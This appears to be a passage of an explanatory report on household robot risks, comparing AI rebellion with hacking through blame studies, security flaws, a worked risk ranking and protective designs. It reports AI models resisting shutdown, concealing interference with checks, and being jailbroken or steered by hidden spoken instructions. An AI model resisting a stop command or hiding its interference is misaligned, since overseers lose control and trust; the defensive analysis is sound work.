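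None of these figures can be used as a probability in a threat model, because fear depends on both how likely people think an event is and how bad they think it would be. Someone who considers rebellion a hundred times less likely than hacking, but a thousand times worse, has good reason to fear rebellion more. A useful survey of robot owners would ask about likelihood and severity separately and name the type of robot.

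### Robots that can refuse a command

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, tested directly whether being able to disobey makes robots seem threatening. They showed American participants a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as only able to follow commands.

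People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots judged robots in general to be a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive. They also viewed robots more negatively and were more opposed to robotics research. Worries about jobs, resources and safety often explained more of these differences than worries about human identity.

The description changed both the robot's autonomy and its ability to disobey, so the experiment cannot separate unease about robots that act unsupervised from unease about robots that refuse orders. A robot can have the first trait without the second, as a robot vacuum does. The experiment also measured perceived threat, which does not necessarily reflect actual danger.

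Refusing can make a robot safer. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* argues that the real threat comes from devious human masters and misunderstood commands rather than disobedient machines. The RoboHarm tests support this, since the danger in them came from obedience. But a maker that advertises a robot's ability to refuse may frighten the buyers it wants to reassure. It would do better to state exactly which orders the robot refuses, and that it never refuses an order to stop.

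### Whom people blame

Rebellion and hacking differ in who is at fault, so how people assign blame is relevant. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people blame a robot as they would a person or a company. They recruited 614 Americans online and kept the 513 who passed their checks. Each participant read one of 12 versions of a story in which a farm manager named Jarvis uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company, or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not, and depending on the weather, the pollution either made many people ill or harmed no one. Participants rated Jarvis's blame and the wrongness of the act from 1 to 7.

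What Jarvis knew had by far the largest effect. The researchers measured effects by partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding what the other factors explain. For blame, partial eta squared was 0.219 for what Jarvis knew and 0.038 for the type of agent. The type of agent made practically no difference to judgements of wrongness.

Participants also attributed knowledge, and a wish to pollute, to the robot about as readily as to the employee and the company. They could have chosen the more cautious description that the robot merely "had information", but they did not prefer it. This matters for judging rebellion because a robot rebels only if it knows what it is doing. However, the story told participants whether the robot knew, so the experiment shows that people accept such a claim about a robot but doesn't test whether they can tell when it is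 true. The story also involved no rebellion, since Jarvis had disobeyed nobody.

When the pollution made people ill, readers blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company. If the robot had known about the pollution, they even blamed it less when people fell ill than when, by luck, nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody has been hurt, people look for a human who can answer for it. The difference between the harmful and lucky outcomes was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and each version of the story had only about 43 readers, so another team would need to replicate this result before anyone relied on it.

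Later work suggests that people can blame several parties at once. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies of harmful decisions by AI systems, with 1,153 participants. Unfairness mainly increased blame for developers, while harmfulness mainly increased blame for users. Neither had much effect on blame for the AI, which depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine. The researchers also varied how autonomous they described the AI as being, but this did not change how autonomous participants thought it was.

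In three further studies reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham asked 628 participants to judge cases from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine both acted independently. In the first two, breaking a norm increased blame about equally for humans and machines.

An experiment at North Carolina State University comes closer to hacking because it varied who controlled the robot. Safety+Health's *Who (or what) gets blamed when robots are involved* reports that 164 participants read about workplace failures and divided the blame among the worker, the robot and the environment. Participants typically held the worker responsible when the worker operated the robot, but were quicker to blame the robot when it worked on its own. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) summarise what appears to be the same experiment, in which an autonomous robot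 received almost as much blame as its human colleague, while a non-autonomous one received about as much as the environment. They also cite a study in which people assigned more responsibility to partners that seemed less capable of acting for themselves, so the effect of autonomy is uncertain.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have told one group that a robot chose to cause harm and another that a hacker made it cause the same harm. In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, Swiderska and Kuester compared the minds people attribute to robots that harm someone intentionally and accidentally, but did not include hacked robots. In the North Carolina experiment, an authorised worker operated the robot, whereas a hacker acts without permission, usually out of sight, and shares responsibility with the maker that left the robot open to attack.

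A simple experiment, still missing from the research, could compare how people judge rebellion, hacking and malfunction. All participants would read that a humanoid robot holding a pan had hit a woman on the shoulder. One group would be told that the AI had knowingly ignored an instruction to keep its distance, another that an intruder had commanded the movement, and a third that a sensor had failed. Participants would estimate how likely such an accident was in the coming year, divide the blame among the robot, maker, owner and any intruder, and say whether they would keep the robot. If the cause affected judgements as little as the type of agent affected blame in Stuart and Kneer's study, about 250 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Without such an experiment, explanations of why people judge rebellion and hacking differently rest mainly on reasoning about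 what each requires.

### What a person has to accept

To believe that someone could hack a robot, a person has to accept that the robot has a flaw and that someone can reach the flaw and wants to use it. The hacker's motive could be money, spite, curiosity or a wish to watch other people, all of which are familiar from other crimes and pranks.

Hacking also has precedents outside robotics. In 2015 a Jeep Cherokee was hacked remotely on the road, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Neupane and colleagues trace the weakness to a missing check on where new software came from, which let the hackers reprogram a chip that could send instructions to the steering and brakes. IOActive found the same omission in household robots. Ecovacs robots were hacked in people's homes in 2024.

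To call a robot's behaviour rebellion is to make a claim about its aims, and a person's own experience is a poor guide to those. People rebel out of anger, pride or a wish for freedom, whereas Palisade's robot dog may have acted only to finish its patrol. A homeowner who sees only a moving arm has little evidence of the robot's aims.

These differences justify treating hacking as the better-supported threat for the robots now in homes. For humanoids, there has been too little time for precedents to occur to say confidently that they will never rebel. Even if 1,000 humanoids each spent a year in a home without rebelling, the true rate of rebellion could still be as high as about 0.3% a year, as with the 1,000 perfect shutdown trials described earlier. This assumes that the owners would have recognised a rebellion.

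### Typical errors

Some people dismiss rebellion because it happens in films. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, robots "came back and killed everybody". The film is not evidence that robots will do this, but refuting its plot does not rule out milder rebellion, such as a humanoid that finishes loading the dishwasher after its owner has told it to stop.

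Other people find rebellion plausible because the robot looks alive. Designers choose eyes, a face and a pleasant voice to influence how buyers feel, so these features are not evidence of what the AI is trying to achieve. If a vacuum and a humanoid ran the same model with the same instructions, the humanoid's face would not give it any additional aims, although its arms would let it do more damage. A robot's looks may also influence people less than expected. *Authentic impediments* (Mays, 2024) found no significant effect of a robot's traits on fear of robots. The strongest predictors were beliefs about what robots are, including beliefs shaped by the media and the belief that robots have agency. Someone who already believes robots have their own plans may therefore also fear a robot that doesn't look alive.

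A security flaw makes hacking possible, but somebody still has to find the flaw and choose to use it on a particular home. People therefore make a different exaggeration when they treat hacking as certain because flaws are common. If, for illustration, a voyeur had used the Shark flaw on 100 randomly chosen vacuums out of the roughly 674,000 within reach, each vacuum would have had about a 1 in 6,700 chance of being hacked. That estimate doesn't apply if an intruder can run a program that does the same thing to every robot at once, or is looking for one particular family.

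Hacking harmed the Ecovacs owners who heard abuse from their robots, even though nobody is known to have been physically injured. Because most of the recorded cases involve vacuums, the lack of known injuries so far is weak evidence about what an intruder could do with a 35 kg humanoid.

### Four questions for either judgement

The same four questions can test a belief in rebellion or a belief in hacking. They work best on a specific claim, because a general one such as "robots are dangerous" includes no mechanism to examine.

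| Question | "The humanoid will carry on after I say stop" | "A stranger will watch us through the vacuum" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the mechanism? | The AI handles the stop command and puts its task first | A stolen password or a missing ownership check opens the live video |
| What is the precedent? | A robot dog in a laboratory | Ecovacs owners in 2024 |
| What would one see beforehand? | Late or incomplete stops, mostly in the middle of a chore | Perhaps an unfamiliar login, but often nothing |
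| How does more capable AI change the answer? | The AI may obey more reliably, but can also find more ways round a stop | Intruders and makers both find flaws more easily |

Asking how the harm would happen helps to identify claims based only on a film or the robot's face. Anyone who says that a humanoid will attack its owner should be able to name the aim it would pursue, the instruction that aim conflicts with and how the robot would get around its stop control. Anyone who says that hackers will get in should name the account, server or wireless link they would use. Hackers can't watch a family through a robot that has no camera, however many security flaws it has.

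A precedent should involve a similar robot, a similar means of access and a similar outcome. The 2015 Jeep hack shows that remote control of a moving machine is possible, but a vacuum's maker may have better or worse checks than the carmaker had then. When the nearest precedent comes from a laboratory, the person making the claim should say what would have to be different in a home.

A warning sign is useful only if it is more common when the claim is true. Suppose that 1 humanoid in 1,000 has an AI that resists being stopped, that half of those robots stop late at least once a week, and that 10% of the others also do so because of noise or a poor microphone. After seeing a late stop, an owner should raise the estimate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 200. The late stop multiplies the odds by five, but noise or a poor microphone is still by far the more likely cause. The owner can learn more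 by comparing stops during a chore with stops while the robot is idle, because a poor microphone should cause late stops in both situations if the noise is the same. A lack of warning signs doesn't prove that a robot is safe, because Gemini often concealed its interference in the software simulations described earlier.

More capable AI can change the answer to each of the other questions. A better model may be less likely to make a mistake because it understands a "stop" command that confused an older one. But it may also plan several steps ahead, where the older one could only continue its patrol. The risk of hacking depends largely on whether the maker or an intruder uses the better tools first. An update can replace a robot's AI overnight, so a judgement about the robot should include the date and software version it applies to.

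## Ranking the risks: a worked example for one household

Suppose a couple with a three-year-old own a robot vacuum with a camera and a 35 kg humanoid that cooks and tidies. Both robots depend on their makers' servers, and the humanoid takes spoken orders. The threats to this household come from the cases and experiments described so far. Ranking them means deciding, for example, whether falls by humanoids, which have never hurt a child, deserve attention before a kind of spying that has already happened.

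### Eight scenarios

The table's evidence level applies to the whole scenario. Brackets show where the evidence for part of it comes from. "Confidence" is the analyst's judgement of how well the rest of the row would hold up against new evidence.

| Scenario | Cause | Level of evidence | Worst harm | Homes at once | Reversible? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fall:** the humanoid loses power and falls on the child | Broken part | Argued only (falls shown in a laboratory) | Death | One | No | Medium |
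| **Hot pan:** the humanoid's AI overlooks the child and tips boiling water over her | Wrong decision | Argued only (missed precautions shown in simulated homes) | Severe burns | One at a time | Partly | Low |
| **Ignored stop:** the humanoid keeps folding a clothes rack on the child's hand after an order to stop | Rebellion | Argued only (resistance shown on a robot dog) | Crushed fingers | One | Partly | Low |
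| **Spying:** a stranger watches and speaks through the vacuum | Compromise | Used against real households | Intimate pictures in a stranger's hands | One to thousands | Access yes, pictures no | High |
| **Fleet takeover:** an intruder moves every humanoid of this model | Compromise | Argued only (takeover of single robots shown on a product on sale) | Death | The whole fleet | No | Low |
| **Spoken order:** someone within earshot gets the humanoid to hit a person | Compromise | Shown on a product on sale, with a mannequin | Severe injury | One, or many through a broadcast | Partly | Low |
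| **Leaked pictures:** a contractor who labels the vacuum's pictures shares some online | Authorised misuse | Used against real households (paid testers) | Intimate pictures in public | Several | No | Medium |
| **Ex-partner:** a parent who has moved out watches the family through the vacuum | Authorised misuse | Argued only (documented with other home devices) | Stalking, possibly violence | One | Access yes, fear only slowly | Medium |

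Some of these entries are debatable. The hot pan affects one home at a time, but every humanoid in the fleet may run the same AI model and could make the same mistake with the same kind of pan. The maker can at least react after the first report, which it would not have time to do in a fleet takeover.

The fleet takeover stays at "argued only", although several flaws suggest it is possible. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists two robot dogs and two humanoids that shared the UniPwn Bluetooth flaw. *CVE-2026-1442*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes weak protection of software updates that appeared to affect everything Unitree sold as of 26 February 2026. Someone could alter an update and the robots would accept it. A fleet takeover would also require getting that update onto the robots without their owners' knowledge, and according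 to the entry there was no publicly documented way to do so.

How reversible the harm is depends on what the intruder obtained. According to Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of*, iRobot's privacy policy allows its connected models to send room names, floor types, detected objects, the robot's movements and details of the Wi-Fi network. The family can change its Wi-Fi password in a few minutes, but what an intruder learns about the layout of the rooms will stay accurate until the family moves.

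### Why chance times harm misleads

A common shortcut is to multiply each scenario's yearly chance by its harm and sort the results. However, this can give a likely scenario with minor harm the same score as an unlikely one with severe harm.

Roughly 7,000 robots responded to Azdoufal when DJI's server failed to check ownership (SlashGear gives 6,700). Suppose each robot in a fleet of 7,000 has a 0.001 chance per year, an invented figure, of a fault that injures someone, and that the faults are independent. The fleet then causes 7,000 × 0.001 = 7 injuries a year on average, with a standard deviation of √(7,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 2.6. Most years would bring between 2 and 12 injuries.

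Now suppose the robots have no such faults but share one security flaw, and that each year there is a 0.001 chance (also an invented figure) that someone uses it to injure one person in every home. The average is again 7 injuries a year.

| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average injuries per year | 7 | 7 |
| Standard deviation | about 2.6 | about 221 |
| Chance of a year with no injuries | about 1 in 1,100 | 999 in 1,000 |
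| Injuries in the worst year of a thousand | about 17 | 7,000 |

The family's yearly chance of an injury is 0.001 whether the faults are independent or come from a shared flaw, but the maker's position is very different. Independent faults lead to a few reports every year, which its engineers can use to find the cause. A shared flaw leads to none until 7,000 families call at once, and our family may then wait a long time for help. A clean record before then does not show that the robots are safe, because even with the flaw present there is a 99% chance of ten years without an incident.

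An attacker's effort also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of homes. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* describes the need for physical access to a vacuum as a significant barrier to using the Shark flaw, but the attacker needed access to only one vacuum before reaching others over the internet. Someone who wouldn't go to that trouble to attack one family may do so to reach half a million.

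Multiplying likelihood by harm also requires a common unit for harms as different as a burn and a leaked photograph, and we have no such unit. Many risk matrices obscure this problem by rating harm from 1 to 5, which treats a death as only five times as bad as a scratch.

### Events that nobody has recorded

Nobody appears to have reported a household humanoid falling on a child. A long enough record without such an accident limits how high the probability can be, but it does not justify entering zero.

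Suppose that humanoids have spent 13,000 robot-years in homes without such a fall, where a robot-year is one robot in use for one year and the 13,000 is an invented figure. If each robot's yearly chance of such a fall is p, the chance of seeing none in that time is (1 − p)^13,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. For a small p, this is very nearly 3 divided by the number of robot-years, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives 3/13,000, or about 0.00023 a year (about 1 in 4,300).

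This figure is an upper bound and should not go into the table as the estimate. A true rate of zero would also produce no falls in 13,000 robot-years. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 1.3 falls on average, but has a 27% chance of producing none.

The rule also assumes complete reporting, among other conditions that household robots rarely meet. If only one such fall in ten became public, the bound would be ten times as high, about 0.0023. Spying is probably reported even less often, since a family that doesn't notice an intruder has nothing to report. Modern Robotics & A.I. calls the practical risk from the recent robot flaws small for most British households. This is a reasonable judgement from the few known cases, but not a measured rate.

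For the bound to apply to a household, the robot-years must also come from homes. Most humanoids sold so far work in factories, laboratories, shops and parks, and a robot in a fenced-off part of a factory has no toddlers near it. If only 1,000 of the 13,000 robot-years had been in homes, the bound would be 0.003. If only one in ten incidents had been reported as well, it would be 0.03, over a hundred times the original figure.

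Finally, the chance has to stay the same over the whole period. If the maker replaced the AI model in all 13,000 humanoids three months ago, only 3,250 robot-years apply to the new model, and the bound for wrong decisions rises to about 0.0009. The years with the old model still count toward the bound for worn joints, because the update did not change the joints.

Attackers' abilities also change. *Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) argues that anyone with current AI tools can now automate attacks that once took expert knowledge. If that is right, years without an attack before these tools existed are a poor guide to the next year. A single publication can also raise the chance of an attack overnight by telling potential intruders where a robot's flaw is.

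Because the 13,000 robots in one fleet share the same servers, a year without a common-cause event such as a fleet takeover counts as one observation (one fleet-year), not 13,000. After ten such years, the upper bound on the chance of a takeover is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26% a year (3/n is too rough for such a small n). Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 3,000 fleet-years without a takeover, and there are nowhere near enough makers for that.

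### From a laboratory trial to a year at home

The risk of an ignored stop has been measured per trial, but we need a rate per year. Palisade's robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials. In each trial, the robot was on a task, its AI could interfere with the stop button, and a person pressed the button. To estimate a yearly rate for our family, we also need to know how often the child's hand gets caught and whether the stop command passes through the AI at all.

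Suppose the chance of a caught hand is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the AI resists 1% of the stop commands that follow. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The yearly chance of both happening is then 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Replacing the 1% with the laboratory's 30% raises it to 3 in 10,000. Entering 30% as the yearly chance would overstate that figure by a factor of 1,000.

The laboratory rate may not carry over to another AI model either. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) infers from the differences between companies' models that resistance comes from particular training choices rather than from something inherent in language models. If that is right, an analyst needs the rate for the model in this humanoid. Thorstad suggests that most results for the other twelve models in the larger software experiment might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

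An average over all stop commands may also underestimate how often the robot would resist in an emergency. People mostly press stop in an emergency while the robot is in the middle of a task, and unfinished tasks seemed to provoke resistance in the laboratory.

### One flaw, two scoring systems

For the scenarios that start with a security flaw, analysts can find ready-made severity scores, usually from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS rates flaws from 0 to 10 and belongs to FIRST, an international association of security teams. In *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) objected that CVSS did not account for physical injury and proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS). RVSS adds the flaw's age and its effect on safety, and distinguishes more kinds of access.

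One of the flaws that Laflamme used to take over the Unitree G1 EDU can serve as the example. Someone nearby can exploit errors in the Wi-Fi set-up to gain full administrator rights without pairing or a password. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), from Croatia's national computer security team, gives the ratings that go into the CVSS 3.1 formula. The first half measures how easily an attacker can use the flaw:

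Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.62

The 0.62 stands for an attack from nearby and the 0.44 for a complicated one. The flaw gets 0.85 twice because the attacker needs neither a login nor any help from the user. The second half measures the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, that is, whether the attacker can read data, change it or stop the system from working. All three have the highest rating, 0.56:

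Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

The sum is 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5, or "high".

RVSS multiplies exploitability by 1.1 because the flaw has been public for between a month and a year. It also adds 1.2 × H inside the square bracket, where H is 0 for no effect on safety, 0.15 for a danger to the surroundings and 0.35 for a danger to people.

| Scoring system | Score for the same flaw |
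|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 7.5 |
| CVSS 4.0 | 7.7 |
| RVSS, no effect on safety | 7.7 |
| RVSS, danger to surroundings | 8.9 |
| RVSS, danger to people | 10.0 |

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published the CVSS 4.0 score in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). The RVSS scores follow from the formulas. The last row applies to a humanoid beside a three-year-old, where the flaw's rating rises from "high" to the top of the scale.

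RVSS accounts better than CVSS for the kind of robot that has the flaw. In one example, its developers reduce a score from 9.1 to 7.7, partly because the affected robots are mostly toys and teaching kits with little strength. But RVSS scores reach the maximum of 10 too easily. A second G1 flaw, which CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639* rates at 8.8 in CVSS, is easier to exploit. Both flaws score 10 in RVSS, though without the cap they would get about 10.4 and 11.7, so an analyst with time to fix only one couldn't use the scores to choose between them. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues also give 10 to a flaw in a slow telepresence robot that they describe as hardly dangerous, the same score as for an industrial arm whose safety functions an intruder could disable. Their paper also gives two different weights for a flaw between one and three years old, 1.2 in the text and 1.3 in the specification.

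CVSS has since become better suited to robots, with safety metrics added in version 4.0 (SecurityWeek). These are easy to overlook because some belong to a supplemental group that does not change the score (FIRST, 2023). An analyst can record a danger to people in the environmental metrics, which do change the score, but the base score in a public database does not include them, so readers have to make that adjustment themselves.

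Neither CVSS nor RVSS can replace the table, because neither formula includes the number of robots within reach or how often anyone attacks them. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and the same is true of RVSS. The percentages that Surve and colleagues calculate for whole robots, from 39.9% to 79.5% for Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit, describe how mature a robot's defences are, not how often it is attacked. A family that ranked its threats by CVSS alone would leave out more than half the table, because threats such as a hot pan or an ex-partner with a valid password involve no software flaw to rate.

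### Changing two assumptions

Multiplying chance by harm has weaknesses, but it helps show which assumptions decide a ranking. The chances and harm points below are all invented. A death counts 1,000 points, severe burns or a severe blow 300, crushed fingers 100, stalking or public pictures 30, and a stranger watching for a while 10. Multiplying each harm's points by its yearly chance gives the expected points, stated here per 1,000 years of family life with these two robots.

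The last two columns each change one thing about the humanoid. The first makes it half-size, so it weighs about 4.4 kg, releases 13 J in a fall instead of 206 J and cannot lift a full pan. The harm points for all five humanoid scenarios drop to a tenth. The second gives the full-size humanoid a more capable AI that makes a tenth as many dangerous mistakes but resists ten times as many stop commands. These factors of ten are invented as well.

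| Scenario | Yearly chance (invented) | Harm points (invented) | Points in 1,000 years | Rank | Rank with half-size humanoid | Rank with more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot pan | 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ex-partner | 1 in 200 | 30 | 150 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Spoken order | 1 in 5,000 | 300 | 60 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Fleet takeover | 1 in 20,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
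| Spying | 1 in 500 | 10 | 20 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Leaked pictures | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Ignored stop | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |

With the smaller humanoid, spying through the vacuum's camera rises from sixth place to third because other risks shrink, although the vacuum is unchanged. The ex-partner moves to first place for the same reason. With the more capable AI, the hot pan falls from first to fifth, and the ignored stop rises only one place even though it becomes ten times as likely.

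The score for the ignored stop is limited because the child's hand has to be caught first. If the AI resisted 30% of stops, as in the laboratory, the risk would score 30 points and rank sixth. Even if it resisted every stop, the score would be 100 points, level with the fall. The score would rise further if the robot caught hands more often, or if the AI did more than finish its chore. A humanoid that planned to injure someone would be a separate scenario, with up to 1,000 harm points and a probability that nobody can estimate.

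Small differences in the table are not meaningful. The spoken order has 60 points and the fleet takeover has 50, but doubling the estimated chance of the takeover would put it ahead, and no evidence would contradict the higher estimate. For a maker or a regulator, the fleet takeover should rank well above fifth, because the points cover only one home and leave out all the others affected on the same day.

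The ranking depends as much on the household's values as on the engineering, and testing the vacuum cannot show whether those values are right. Parents who consider a stranger watching their child ten times as bad as it is rated in the table would give spying 200 points and rank it second.

Tests are more useful for assessing the hot-pan risk, whose rank depends most on how capable the AI is. A tester could place a child-sized dummy in the kitchen, have the humanoid carry pans of cold water past it a few hundred times, and count the spills. Estimating a yearly rate would also require counting how often the family cooks with the child in the room.

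## Choosing protections and checking that they work

In the worked example, the hot pan and the ex-partner ranked highest. No single protection stops both, because limiting the speed of the humanoid's arm does not affect an ex-partner who has a valid password, and a child can still be scalded however good the password is. It therefore helps to match each protection with the causes of harm it covers.

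| Protection | Broken part or software fault | Wrong decision or rebellion | Compromise | Authorised misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller that limits speed and force | Yes, except falls | Fast or forceful movements | Fast or forceful movements | Fast or forceful movements |
| Physical stop that bypasses the AI | If someone reaches it in time | If someone reaches it in time | If someone reaches it in time | If someone reaches it in time |
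| Redundant sensors | Random sensor faults | Some misperceptions | Only if the attacker cannot feed them all | No |
| Ownership check on the server | No | No | Outsiders using their own accounts | No |
| Signed updates | Damaged downloads | No | Software altered by outsiders | No |
| One key per robot | No | No | Limits a stolen key to one robot | No |
| Shutter over the camera | Accidental filming | Unwanted filming | Watching, but not listening | Watching, but not listening |

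The safety controller and the physical stop protect against the most causes of harm because they act on the movement itself, wherever the command came from. They don't protect privacy. Defences inside the AI model can reduce the number of dangerous commands, but in tests they let through too many attacks to replace the controller or the stop.

### A safety controller that the main computer cannot override

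In a typical design, the controller is a small processor between the main computer and the motor electronics. It reads the position of each joint and the current in each motor many times a second, and uses them to calculate speed and force. If the main computer orders a movement above the limit, the controller reduces it. If the arm moves too fast anyway, the controller cuts the motor's power or, in a walking robot, starts a controlled descent. The main computer also sends the controller a regular signal, and the controller treats any interruption as a fault.

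These protections fail if the main computer can change the limits, the controller's software or the sensor readings. In the RoboPAIR study, the Go2's AI could switch off obstacle avoidance. Surve and colleagues cite experiments on industrial robots in which tampering with the controller's software and settings undermined basic safety properties. A maker can store the limits in memory that only a tool plugged in under the casing can rewrite, but correcting a wrong limit then takes a repair visit or a recall.

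Choosing the speed limit is also difficult. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg hits an adult's head, which weighs 4.4 kg. By the contact formula used earlier for the vacuum, the arm can move at no more than about 0.3 m/s to keep the energy below the forehead's pain limit of 0.06 J. At that speed, the hand would take two seconds to move 60 cm, so the maker will want a higher limit when nobody is near. But if the controller relies on the AI's vision system to detect whether someone is near, it depends on the computer it is meant to restrain. A distance sensor wired directly to the controller is cruder, but the AI can't influence its readings.

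A speed limit would do little about the hot pan, because the controller has no information about what the hand is holding. For that risk, the family needs a rule about who can be in the kitchen while the humanoid cooks.

A stop button should be wired to the safety controller and stay engaged until someone releases it. For a walking robot, the controller might allow two seconds for kneeling before cutting the power. The kneeling program should run on the controller, since a hijacked main computer would otherwise keep control for those two seconds. The button also has to be within reach. Someone the robot has pinned against a worktop can't press a button on its back, so a second one on the wall is useful.

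Factories have used independent limits and hard-wired stops for decades, but nobody seems to have published a trial of them on humanoids in homes. A maker can at least measure how reliably its own stop button works. By the rule of three, about 3,000 presses in a row without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the stop fails less than once in 1,000 presses. A test rig that pressed the button once a minute would need 50 hours. The result would cover only random failures under the test conditions, and an attacker would look for a condition in which the stop doesn't work.

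### Why a second sensor may not help against an attacker

Suppose each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing unnoticed in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. If 5% of failures come from something that affects both sensors, such as dust or a shared software error, the chance is about 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. That is about 50 times as high, but still only one-twentieth of the chance of failure with one sensor.

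An intruder who controls the robot's middleware can replace both readings with matching false ones, so comparing them won't detect the attack. Surve and colleagues found that researchers usually test sensor defences against one kind of attack at a time, rather than a coordinated attack on several sensors. The case for redundancy is therefore much stronger for faults than for attacks. A coordinated attack is harder if the robot uses different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and an ultrasonic rangefinder, and separate wires connect them to the safety controller.

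### Checks that stop outsiders but not the maker

Direct evidence for ownership checks comes from robots on sale. After DJI and Unitree corrected their checks, the researchers could no longer gain access by the same method.

The maker signs an update by calculating a signature from the update file and a secret key. The robot holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If anyone changes even one character of the file, the check fails. The robot also has to refuse old versions, because an old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

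If each robot has its own key, an attacker who extracts the key from one robot cannot use it to impersonate the others. The server still has to restrict what each key can access, which Shark's cloud did not do.

None of these measures protects against the maker, which runs the server, issues the keys and signs the updates. Requiring two employees to approve every update would make it harder for one dishonest engineer to plant malicious code, but would not stop a company acting on a government's orders. Protection against the maker has to work inside the home, such as a camera shutter or a robot that works without the cloud.

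### Settling conflicts between safety and security

Hashemi and Hung found a notable conflict between security, privacy and safety requirements in home robots, which limited computing power and energy make worse. A good way to settle such a conflict is to ask what happens if each protection fails or the wrong person gains control of it.

A maker that can stop its robots remotely could end a fleet takeover within minutes, but an intruder with the same power could leave thousands of people without the robots they rely on. Anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot without logging in. A stop command from outside should require a login and should move the robot to a safe position rather than freeze it while it is holding a pot in the air. The household should then be able to restart the robot by hand, with its network connection off, so that an intruder cannot keep it disabled or regain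 control of it after an emergency stop.

Fast updates close security holes but can bring new faults. Suppose an update contains a fault that shows up within a day on 1 robot in 1,000. If the maker installs it on 300 robots first, the chance that at least one will show the fault that day is only 26%. With 3,000 robots, the chance is 95%. A day's delay is usually acceptable if no attackers are known to be using the security hole. If they are, the maker can switch off the affected function, such as live video, on its server while it tests the repair. Keeping security repairs separate from changes to the AI model also helps, because a small repair needs less testing. The robot should install either kind of update only while on its charger.

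Disconnecting the network can also disable safety devices. An owner who suspects that someone has hacked the robot may want to unplug the router, but if her elderly father lives with the robot, that could disconnect his fall alarm. She can instead block only the robot in the router's settings. It is better still to give the alarm its own mobile connection from the start, so that it works even when the router is unplugged.

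### Design steps and tests for the maker

A maker should start by removing hazards, because a part that isn't there can't fail or be misused. A lighter arm hits with less force, and a vacuum that navigates by laser has no pictures to leak. The maker can then add the safety controller and the access checks, and test the result on finished robots.

| Test | The robot passes if |
|---|---|
| Log in with an unrelated account and request another robot's video, map and controls | The server refuses every request |
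| Extract the key from one robot and use it to reach another | The other robot does not respond |
| Offer an altered update, then an old one with a valid signature | The robot installs neither |
| Show and speak hidden instructions during a harmless task | The robot does not follow them |
| Press stop at awkward moments in a chore | The robot reaches a safe position without dropping what it holds |
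| Cut the power and the network separately while a crash-test dummy stands nearby | The forces on the dummy stay below the injury limits |
| Give testers full control of the main computer and ask them to cause a dangerous movement | The safety controller enforces every limit |

The last test is the most informative because its results apply to software faults, wrong decisions, rebellion and intruders. Testers can run it without first breaking in. A maker that only tests how hard the robot is to break into will not learn what an intruder could do afterwards.

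Makers have the fewest proven remedies for hidden instructions. Surve and colleagues write that weaknesses in how robots interact with people are well documented, but that practical, validated defences are scarce. A robot that fails this test may need tighter limits, such as a short list of permitted movements. The maker should repeat all the tests after any update that could affect the results, and have outsiders run some of them, since its own engineers tend to share the assumptions behind the design.

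### What a buyer can check

A buyer can compare robots by their price per year of security support. A €500 vacuum with five years of updates costs €100 per supported year, while a €350 vacuum with two years costs €175. Updates repair known flaws, as the fixes described earlier show, but a company that runs out of money may not deliver the updates it promised.

A buyer can check what works without the cloud by disconnecting the robot from Wi-Fi during the return period and trying to start it, stop it and send it back to its charger. The closures of Neato and Moxie showed how much robots differ in what they can do offline. The test also shows what the robot will do during an ordinary internet outage.

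A household doesn't need a study to confirm that a sliding shutter works, because solid plastic blocks the camera's view. But the shutter leaves the microphone on, and a robot that navigates by camera can't clean with the shutter closed. A vacuum without a camera is the better choice for a household that doesn't need live video, although it still makes a floor plan.

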